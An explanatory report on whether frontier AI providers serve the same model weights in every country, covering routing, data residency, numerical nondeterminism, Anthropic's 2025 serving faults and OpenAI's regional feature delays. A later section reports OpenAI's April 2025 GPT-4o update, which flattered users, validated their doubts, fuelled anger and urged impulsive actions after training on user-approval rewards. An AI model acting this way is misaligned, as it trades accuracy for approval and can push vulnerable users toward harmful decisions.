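# Whether frontier AI providers serve identical model weights in every country

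## What it means to serve the same model everywhere

A frontier AI provider is a company that trains one of the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to it. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, Anthropic sells Claude and Google sells Gemini. Customers normally never receive the model. They type a question into an app, or their software sends one through an API (a programming interface), and a data centre that may be on another continent computes the answer. Customers see a product name and some text, so it is hard for them to tell whether they are using the same model in Berlin and in Abu Dhabi.

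The core of a model is a very large set of numbers called weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced by the legislation archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. After training, the company saves the weights in a file and copies it onto many servers. Running the trained model to produce an answer, called inference, does not change the weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), said that the model file never changes and that every server loads the same frozen copy. A company serves identical weights in every country if the servers it uses for each country all load copies of the same file.

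### From request to answer

A typical exchange with a chat app runs roughly like this:

1. The app sends the user's message to the provider, along with account details and technical data such as the internet address.
2. Routing software picks a model and a group of servers to run it.
3. The provider places a system prompt before the message. These are instructions that the user usually doesn't see. The provider may also add memory (facts saved from earlier chats), files and web search results.
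4. The model uses its weights to compute, from all this text, a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word.
5. A sampling step picks one token from those probabilities and adds it to the text. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the answer is complete.
6. A safety classifier, which is a separate and smaller model, checks the request, the answer or both, and can block them.
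7. The app displays the result, perhaps with links or labels, and without any functions that the provider has switched off for that user.

Everything here except the weights belongs to the serving stack. The order varies, and classifiers often run before the model has written anything.

None of the seven steps changes a model's weights; only further training does. But routing determines which weights produce the answer, and a classifier can change the routing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that when a classifier declines a request, another Claude model will usually still answer it. In the Claude apps, this switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off, so a model other than the one the user selected may reply partway through a conversation. Anthropic warns that the classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can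 trigger them. If search results differ between two countries, one user could in principle get an answer from the chosen model and the other from its substitute, even though nobody decided to treat the countries differently.

Anthropic makes the same distinction between weights and stack. A model ID, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, is the exact name a developer uses to request one released version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model ID stay fixed, while the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

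Outsiders can inspect little of the stack. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and none of these prompts applies to the API.

### Where a country can enter

The most direct signal of a user's rough location is their internet address. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects the user's country, time zone, device details and payment information, and it works out a general area partly to give more accurate responses. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a user whose address points to San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, and ChatGPT sends a search provider the query "top restaurants San Francisco". A virtual private network, which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else, can change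 the result, as can a home city in saved memory.

The account has its own country, set by billing or an employer's contract. It also has a subscription plan, which can distort comparisons between countries. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of August 2026 free users got GPT-5.6 Luna by default and had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol. A subscriber in Norway using Sol and a free user in Kenya would have had different weights because of their plans rather than their locations. A phone can also share its exact position, although ChatGPT leaves this off unless the user allows it.

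Language works differently because it is part of the question the model receives. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) put 60 short questions about matters such as taxes and labour protections to seven models, once in English and once in Mandarin, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models answered 74.5% of the English questions based on US rules and 53.3% of the Mandarin ones based on China's. The direction was the same in all seven models. Wang and Suresh caution that companies may add hidden instructions to models reached through an API, so their results describe deployed products and not weights in isolation. But they ran three of the seven on their own machines from published weights, so those models certainly used the same weights for both languages.

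Finally, the model need not run where the user is. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, developers who use Claude can restrict processing to the United States or keep the default, "global", which allows processing in any available region. A separate setting controls where the company stores the customer's data. Amazon's cloud service offers a middle option. In the Sydney example in AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a customer can keep requests within Australia or allow them to be sent to other supported regions in Asia and the Pacific. Two people in the same city may therefore get answers from servers in different countries, and one server may handle requests from several countries.

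### Four separate claims

"The same model everywhere" can mean any of these:

- Same weights per name: a model ID stands for one set of weights, wherever the request comes from.
- Same choice of models: customers in every country can pick from the same list of model IDs.
- Same default model: customers who pick nothing get the same model ID in every country.
- Same behaviour: the same question gets the same kind of answer in every country.

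"Name" has to mean the model ID here, because a product name can cover different versions of a model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced an update to GPT-5.6 Sol that kept the name. 9to5Mac described the updated version as tuned for everyday conversation. If the tuning involved further training, the weights behind "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT changed that day for reasons unrelated to users' countries.

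A provider can use the same weights for each model name everywhere and still offer different models in different places. OpenAI lets some business and education customers have their answers computed inside a chosen region. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, GPT-5.2 was the only model available with that option in the United Arab Emirates as of June 2026. Its weights there may be identical to those of the GPT-5.2 that runs in Texas, but customers who choose the option have fewer models to use.

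A provider can also offer the same choice of models in two places but set different defaults. Microsoft offers Anthropic's models inside Copilot, its office assistant. They are on by default for most commercial customers but off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom, where an administrator can turn them on. Government and sovereign clouds have no such switch, so the choice differs there too. The default also depends on the product. Microsoft notes that in the same European countries, a separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint is on by default for organisations whose accounts date from after March 25, 2026.

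Behaviour can differ even when the default is the same. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models 100 open-ended requests that had nothing to do with geography, and told the models which of 193 countries the user was in. Without that information, at most 0.04% of answers mentioned the country. When one line in the system prompt named it, the rate rose to 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.2% for GPT-5-nano. When a short user profile above the request named it instead, Claude's rate was 16.0%. Gemini 3 Flash, asked for the plot of an action film for a user in Australia, set the chase in Sydney. The full effect is probably larger than these figures, since Col and Chan mainly searched for place names and would have missed changes in slang or cultural framing.

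Offering the same list of models and the same default worldwide doesn't prove that the weights are the same either, because a company could still load different weights under the same model ID in one country. Matching answers across countries to every question anyone has tried would make that less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

### Borderline cases

Numerical precision is the hardest case to classify. A computer stores each weight to a limited number of digits, and a provider can round the weights further to save memory and money. If one region uses the original weights and another uses a rounded copy, nobody has trained a new model, but the numbers differ and the two versions will sometimes give different answers. The weights are not strictly identical, though "the same model at lower precision" is a fair description of the rounded copy.

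The arithmetic can also vary in precision while the file stays the same, which is a difference in the serving stack. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such fault. Claude computed next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but on Google's TPU chips the software converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then disagreed, and occasionally that token dropped out of consideration.

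An adapter is a small set of added weights that modifies a model without changing its original weights. If a provider used one in a single country, people there would be using different weights from everyone else, even though the provider could truthfully say that the base model is the same worldwide. The adapter's numbers count as weights under California's definition because they are adjusted in training and help turn inputs into outputs.

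ChatGPT in the Emirates uses an older model, GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 is the same file everywhere, that name refers to the same weights in every country, and only the choice of models differs. But if "ChatGPT" counts as the name, the weights differ between Abu Dhabi and London.

### Why different answers do not prove different weights

A chatbot's wording usually changes when it is asked the same question twice, because sampling involves chance. Developers can often remove that chance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the server always take the most probable token, but the answers can still differ. In September 2025, Thinking Machines reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a single open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers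 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged from there.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of an addition can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in a total can reverse their ranking, and every later token depends on the one chosen. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

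Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing only the number or version of the graphics chips significantly changed a model's answers. Data centres in different countries may well have different chips. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds and aims for equal quality on all of them, which is a weaker standard than identical text.

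Even a lasting difference in quality does not prove that two customers are using different models. In August 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs, and the answers got worse. At the worst hour the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Amazon's cloud the peak was 0.18%, and on Google's the share stayed below 0.0004%. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. Two customers comparing answers that month could have found a steady gap in quality and suspected different models, but Anthropic traced the problem to infrastructure bugs alone.

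In a hypothetical case that combines these mechanisms, four people ask the same assistant how much notice an employer must give before dismissing them. The assistant tells the user in Toronto that employers generally don't have to give any, which is the usual rule in the United States but wrong for Ontario. The user in Berlin gets the German statutory periods, with links. The user in Singapore, who writes in Chinese, gets mainland China's rules. The user in Abu Dhabi gets two sentences recommending a lawyer.

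Identical weights could produce all four answers. In Toronto, the prompt was in English and didn't mention Canada, so the model leaned towards US law. In Berlin, the app looked up the user's location and ran a web search, which added German legal pages to the model's context. In Singapore, the language of the question shaped the answer. In Abu Dhabi, the provider may have added a line about legal advice to the system prompt, or a classifier may have blocked a fuller answer.

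Different weights could produce the same four responses. The provider might serve North America a version that drew mostly on US legal material in post-training, the stage after the main training run that shapes a model's behaviour. Germany might have an adapter trained on German law. Requests in Chinese might go to a separate model, and the Emirates might still have an older version that declines legal questions more readily.

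The users can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. The one in Berlin can turn web search off, and the one in Singapore can ask again in English. The one in Toronto can add "in Ontario", although a model with different weights would probably get that right too. The one in Abu Dhabi can send the question through the API under an exact model ID, which avoids the app's system prompt. If a difference disappears, the serving stack is the likelier explanation. If it persists over many repetitions with the same model ID, prompt and settings, different weights become a serious possibility. Distinguishing them from the effects of rounding and hardware takes statistical tests on large numbers of answers.

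## The promise that each model name has fixed weights

If a model name always refers to one fixed set of weights, everyone who uses that name gets the same weights, wherever they are. Anthropic comes closest to promising this. Under its rule, each model ID refers to a single snapshot (a saved version of the model) whose weights stay fixed, and any improved version gets a new ID.

The promise covers model IDs but not aliases, which are shorter names that Anthropic also accepts for some models older than the Claude 4.6 generation. An alias points to a model's newest snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated release of Sonnet 4.5, so it would point to different weights if Anthropic released another. Newer names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 are fixed IDs, even though they also lack a date.

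The promise also does not cover the serving stack. Anthropic tells developers that if a previously stable model starts behaving oddly, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

### What OpenAI and Google promise

On its developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offers snapshots so that a model's "performance and behavior remain consistent", but doesn't mention weights. Taken literally, this promise is broader than Anthropic's, because behaviour depends on the whole serving stack. It is also vaguer, because OpenAI could adjust the weights slightly and still call the behaviour consistent.

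A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI kept the same model IDs but advised customers to rerun their tests on images. It didn't specify whether the fix changed any weights, but it could have, because image encoders often have weights of their own.

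Google makes the weakest promise of the three, telling developers only that stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It also offers "latest" names, which switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, has similar aliases that move automatically to the newest stable model. OpenAI's equivalent is chat-latest, which points to the newest model for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI updated it four times between late June and late November 2026.

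In the ChatGPT app, a model's weights can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an October 2025 update that trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately. Training changes weights, so "GPT-5 Instant" referred to different weights before and after the update. The update reached users gradually, so for a while two people could have had different versions for reasons unrelated to their countries.

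OpenAI later updated GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant under their existing names too, mostly to improve the style of their answers. It didn't explain how it made these changes. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models in its cloud catalogue and labels each version with a date. It lists versions of gpt-5-chat, gpt-5.2-chat and gpt-chat-latest dated October 3, 2025, February 10, 2026 and May 28, 2026. OpenAI announced updates to GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant on those same days. New instructions alone would hardly need a new model version, so these three updates probably involved new weights.

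Two other changes, both in January 2026, did not alter the weights, though a user could easily have mistaken either for a new model. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt that gives GPT-5.2 Instant its default personality. It also shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers. It mistakenly shortened the "Extended" setting as well, and restored it on February 4.

### What the companies promise about countries

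None of the three companies mentions countries in its rules on model names. Anthropic's rule implies that a model ID has the same weights in every country, because an ID with a single snapshot can't have one snapshot for Germany and another for India. But this is an inference, since the rule is about changes over time.

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* comes closest to an explicit promise about what customers get in different places. This sales page, for organisations that need to keep their data in a particular region, offers the same Claude models "with the same intelligence and performance", although some advanced features vary between cloud platforms. A copy of the weights rounded to save memory could satisfy this promise of equal quality if Anthropic judged the copy equally capable.

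Providers also give related assurances. AWS's *Available models* promises that Claude Platform on AWS, one of two ways to use Claude through Amazon, has the same models and model IDs as Anthropic's own API, but it doesn't address where the models run. Microsoft says its global and regional services can perform "the exact same inference operations", though their billing, scale and performance differ substantially. OpenAI promises eligible ChatGPT customers that their content will stay in a chosen region and that the model will run there, but it could keep that promise with any weights.

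### How requests move between regions

The way cloud companies distribute requests is indirect evidence that the weights are uniform. Amazon Bedrock, the other way to use Claude through Amazon, also offers models from other developers. AWS groups its data centres into regions such as Frankfurt, Mumbai and Oregon, and AWS gives Bedrock customers up to three choices, depending on the model:

- In-region: the request stays in the one region the customer names.
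- Geographic: AWS can use any supported region within a larger area, such as the European Union, Japan or the United States.
- Global: AWS can use any supported commercial region in the world.

The customer chooses between the last two with a prefix. For Claude Fable 5.2, adding "global." to the Bedrock model ID allows worldwide routing and leaves the rest of the ID unchanged.

AWS announced the global option for one Claude model in *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) and later extended it to others. According to AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference*, the system tries to process each request in the region it came from. If that region is busy, it looks for spare capacity elsewhere, taking network delay into account. AWS tells its Swiss customers that it routes requests from Zurich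 in real time according to capacity and performance. A company there might have one request processed in Zurich and the next in Oregon, and could find out only by checking its logs, which record the region that processed each request.

This arrangement makes sense only if the copies are interchangeable. If the Oregon copy had extra training that made it decline more medical questions, the Zurich company's health app would become stricter whenever Swiss servers were busy, and its developers wouldn't know why. AWS's permission system also treats the copies as one model. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that the resource name for a globally routed model deliberately omits the region. A shared name doesn't prove that the files match, but a company that maintained regional versions would probably need a way to tell them apart.

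In many places, including its São Paulo, Cape Town, Mumbai and Singapore regions, AWS offers Claude Sonnet 5.5 only through global routing. Requests from São Paulo may therefore run on servers that also handle requests from other continents, which would make it hard to serve a separate Brazilian version.

The inference applies only to copies in the global pool, which excludes government and sovereign clouds. AWS could also reserve a different version for customers who choose geographic routing, and nothing about the global pool would reveal it. Even within the pool, copies can be interchangeable in practice without being identical, for example if some have slightly rounded weights.

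### The economic argument and its weak points

Providers also have commercial reasons to use one set of weights everywhere. The argument is that separate versions cost money to train, test and maintain, make it harder to share servers, and each need their own safety tests. Each of these premises is plausible but open to objection.

Providers can often avoid the cost of training by changing the software around a model. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations of four existing models. These configurations use software tailored to clinical questions and, for web searches, a dedicated index of medical sources. A provider could similarly adapt an assistant to a country's laws. But an adapter or some extra post-training costs far less than training a new model, and OpenAI does train some special versions. It describes GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only approved security professionals can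 use, as purpose-trained. OpenAI might also train a version to win a contract with a large country.

Someone has to test and fix a model version for as long as it is in use, and help customers move off it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for retiring a generally available model and three months for a specialised variant. OpenAI is also closing the service that lets customers train their own versions of its models. Organisations new to the service lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. This fits the premise that extra versions are costly to maintain, although OpenAI doesn't give cost as the reason. But Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 60 versions of OpenAI's models for global use, including older ones and models for speech and images. One more version for a large market would add little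 to the maintenance work.

Sharing servers between regions can reduce the total number needed. Suppose Europe needs 100 servers during its day and 40 at night, and East Asia needs the same at opposite hours. Together they need 200 servers if each region has its own, but only 140 if they share. If the regions used different weights, idle servers in Asia would have to load the European version before they could handle European requests.

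Actual prices suggest a smaller benefit. AWS charges about 10% less for global than for geographic routing, and Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard price to keep processing in the United States. Customers who pay to stay in one region have already given up most of the benefit of a worldwide pool, so giving them different weights would lose little more. Adapters weaken the premise further, because a server can keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each customer's requests.

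Safety tests are better evidence about the version tested than about any other. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the safety report for o3 because both names used the same underlying model. A provider couldn't reuse a report this way for a country-specific model with its own weights. Even small changes can have side effects. Earlier that month, OpenAI had withdrawn a new snapshot of o4-mini after less than a week. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found that more content was triggering flags.

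But the o4-mini snapshot had already reached users, and OpenAI updates its models often. It announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026, less than two weeks after the model's launch. Any testing these updates need doesn't stop the company from making them. Local tests are still needed if the weights are uniform, because a different system prompt or classifier can also change what users see.

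Together, the premises imply that serving the same weights everywhere is the cheapest default. They don't rule out an exception for a government or a large customer willing to pay for one.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

Copies of a model with identical weights can perform differently. Anthropic explained in its postmortem that three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September 2025.

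| Fault | Dates | Models | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 18 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API, on Google's TPU chips |
| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API, on Google's TPU chips |

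The routing fault, which sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long inputs, at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic didn't specify whether the long-input servers used the same weights, so this fault is weaker evidence than the other two that identical weights can give answers of unequal quality.

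Anthropic gave no percentages for the two TPU faults. One came from a configuration error on August 25 and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, and obvious syntax errors in code.

The fault that lost the most probable token had a longer history. Claude models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits each one across tens of chips or more, and the software has to compare candidates on different chips to choose the next token. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025, it fixed the mismatch in numerical precision that it believed was the cause and removed the workaround.

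That exposed another bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly without ranking every candidate exactly. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results on TPUs. The same code returned correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

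Neither TPU fault affected customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI, which organisations also use to keep their Claude requests within a region. A European company using Opus 4.1 through Bedrock in the last week of August would have avoided the Thai characters that an American developer using Anthropic's API might have seen.

Anthropic itself took weeks to find the causes. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints seemed to conflict because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

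## ChatGPT in Europe in April 2025: delayed memory and a sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI made two changes to ChatGPT that can be compared, one to a regional feature and one to the model's weights. On April 10 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past chats, except in Europe. Two weeks later it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. For one weekend, subscribers in Chicago and Prague probably had the same flattering model, but only the Chicago subscribers had the new memory feature.

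### Memory arrives late in Europe

ChatGPT already had a simpler kind of memory. Since 2024 it had kept "saved memories", short notes on things like a user's job or preferred format for meeting notes. Users could read and delete these memories. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, updated April 2025) describes the new kind, "chat history", as insights that ChatGPT gathers from past conversations to improve later ones.

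OpenAI released the memory feature first to subscribers on the paid Plus and Pro plans. Its notice, reproduced in iClarified's *ChatGPT Can Now Reference All Your Past Chats*, excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* (2025) reported the same exclusion. In *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user in the Czech Republic who wanted to start paying for ChatGPT to get the feature was dismayed that it was unavailable there.

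OpenAI listed the excluded countries in the notice but didn't explain why it excluded them. Privacy law is the most likely reason. A profile built from years of chats is personal data, and all the excluded countries apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation or a similar national law.

The feature reached European subscribers on May 8, 2025, four weeks after its launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. It was off by default there until subscribers turned on "Reference chat history" in their settings. Elsewhere, paid users who already had memory on got the upgrade automatically. OpenAI kept this difference when it gave free users a lighter version on June 3. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that free users in Europe saw a prompt before the feature started. From then on, people in Europe could have the same memory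 as everyone else on their plan, but they had to opt in. Many people never change a default, so the gap in actual use may have been much wider than the gap in availability.

### How memory changes an answer

ChatGPT's memory feature adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison (2025) described in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* how ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of a user's past conversations, updates it often and inserts it into each new chat.

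Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. It listed his programming interests, his cooking, his fondness for pelicans, his device, the local hour, the average length of his messages and the share of his chats that had gone to each model. It also gave his country as the United States, with a note that this could be wrong if he was using a virtual private network. A model can misquote its own input, but the printout included details the model could hardly have guessed, such as the exact version of the app.

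Col and Chan found that a line about the user's country can change answers to unrelated questions. With the new memory on, ChatGPT's input could contain such a line even if the user had never mentioned a country.

Willison noticed the effect when he uploaded a photo of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, it replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. A subscriber in Prague in April 2025 could have sent the same photo and prompt to the same weights, but ChatGPT would have had no chat history to draw on.

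Memory also spoiled one of his experiments. He had asked OpenAI's o3 model to work out where a photo was taken, but had to start again when he realised that it could infer where he lived from earlier chats. Anyone who compares ChatGPT across countries with memory switched on risks the same mistake. Web searches can differ too, because since April 16, 2025, ChatGPT has been able to use memories to write search queries.

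Memories can influence weights indirectly, because OpenAI may train future models on chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user opts out. But that training would go into a model for everyone, not a separate set of weights for one user or country.

### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

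Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of uncritical praise and of support for delusions and destructive ideas.

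OpenAI traced the fault to training. It makes such updates by post-training a base model again, so each one has new weights. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the finished model behaves.

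The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution.

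The update was almost certainly worldwide. OpenAI's release notes often list countries where a feature is delayed, as they did for memory, but the entries for the GPT-4o update and its reversal list none. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, discussed the difficulty of having a single default personality for 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o traffic was using the previous version and mentioned no exceptions.

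Even so, users did not all switch at the same moment, and the same was true of the GPT-5 Instant update later that year. OpenAI had tried the new GPT-4o on a small number of users before the release, and the release and the rollback each took about a day. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year.

In response to the new suspicion that memory was to blame, OpenAI also said it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly. Willison (2025), who had been wary of the feature from the start, concluded that memory might have contributed but that nobody had shown it to be the cause.

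Memory could make a sycophantic model's flattery more specific. Suppose a user has spent months telling ChatGPT about an unfinished novel and a wish to quit work. Given only today's question, a model trained to please can praise the idea only in general terms. With a summary of those months in its input, it can tell the user that the novel shows real talent and that it is time to resign.

### Europe as a comparison group

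From April 25 to April 27, the updated GPT-4o was in use everywhere, as far as OpenAI's accounts show, but subscribers in Europe did not have the new memory. This overlap between the two events is a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher divide people into groups.

If a fault in the weights caused the increase in flattery, subscribers in Europe should have seen roughly as much flattery as subscribers elsewhere. If the new memory caused it, subscribers in Europe should have seen no increase. If memory amplified a fault in the weights, flattery should have risen everywhere, but most among subscribers outside Europe.

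As an invented example, suppose the share of flattering answers rose from 10% to 30% among subscribers in Europe and from 12% to 38% among those in the United States. The new memory couldn't have caused the 20-point rise in Europe, since nobody there had it. The rise in the United States was 26 points, so the extra 6 points would be an estimate of what memory added to the effect of the update. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently that weekend.

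Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives real figures by country. The public evidence is mostly anecdotal, and a screenshot of a flattering answer rarely shows the user's country, plan and memory settings. The reports that VentureBeat called widespread therefore can't be sorted into the groups used in the calculation.

A single well-documented case from Europe would show that the flattery could occur without the new memory, and it would suggest that Europe had received the retrained model. It wouldn't show whether memory made the flattery worse elsewhere. It also wouldn't show that the European and American weights were identical, because two slightly different versions could share the same fault. A shortage of European complaints would prove even less, because people may have complained in languages that the English-speaking press didn't follow, or the model may have flattered less in those languages.

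European users also had some memory, because ChatGPT's older saved memories feature had spread to more countries since 2024. That feature had also come late to Europe, since OpenAI left out Europe and Korea when it opened the feature to all Plus subscribers in April 2024. BGR later described a memory setting, apparently this older one, as off by default in the EU, so only some Europeans had saved memories that weekend. The GPT-4o update also changed when the model saved a memory.

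Comparisons within the United States would have shown the effect of memory better than a comparison with Europe. Free users everywhere lacked the new memory until June, so a free user and a Plus subscriber in the same American city differed in memory but shared a country and a language. An even better test would have been for one subscriber to ask the same question in an ordinary chat and in a Temporary Chat, which doesn't use memory. With enough questions and repetitions, this would have separated the effect of memory from that of the weights.

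The order of events also suggests that the new weights caused the flattery. American subscribers had the new memory for two weeks before the update, and they kept it after the rollback. On April 28 and 29, OpenAI removed the retrained model and restored an earlier version, which it described as more balanced. If memory alone had caused the flattery, restoring the older model shouldn't have helped. This argument relies on OpenAI's judgement of the restored version, but it doesn't depend on sorting complaints by country.

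OpenAI says the new instructions it added to the system prompt on Sunday night relieved much of the problem while the faulty weights were still in use. If it had added them only in Europe, European users would have found ChatGPT less flattering than Americans did, and might reasonably have concluded that they had a different model.

### Delays since then

European users have continued to wait for some features. In OpenAI's release notes, and in later entries copied in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, the length of the wait varies from a week to more than two months:

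| Feature | First release | Arrival in Europe | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past chats (Plus and Pro) | April 10, 2025 | May 8, 2025 | 28 days |
| GitHub connection for research tasks (Plus and Pro) | May 8, 2025 | May 15, 2025 | 7 days |
| Computer History, a record of activity on a Mac (Pro) | August 13, 2026 | August 20, 2026 | 7 days |
| Dots, agents that keep working between chats (Pro) | September 29, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 64 days |

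These features all involve a user's files, accounts or activity, as does Health, which lets ChatGPT use people's medical records. OpenAI excluded Europe from the limited release of Health that began in January 2026, and as of November it offered the feature only in the United States.

New models usually don't have this delay. OpenAI released GPT-5 worldwide in August 2025 and began releasing GPT-6.2 globally in ChatGPT's chat tab on November 23, 2026. Four days earlier, it had started rolling out a redesigned mobile app, but not in Europe or Korea. Europeans were also waiting for the Dots agent, although Pro subscribers in all supported regions could already use its model, GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, in October 2026.

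In January 2026 OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to find details in past chats, and Plus and Pro users got this worldwide at once. OpenAI made a larger change on June 4, when it introduced a new memory system called dreaming. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process goes through many conversations and keeps a summary up to date. The April 2025 memory used an early version of this process alongside saved memories, but the new system can work without saved memories.

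OpenAI first released the new system to Plus and Pro users in the United States. It promised the system to other countries within weeks, so this time users in Canada and Japan had to wait along with those in Europe. The system was still rolling out across plans and countries on June 12, and the release notes don't give a date for its arrival in Europe. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says only that memory features can vary by region and plan. Free users had to wait partly because of cost. OpenAI wrote that it had only recently made the system cheap enough to offer them, after cutting its computing needs to about a fifth of their previous level.

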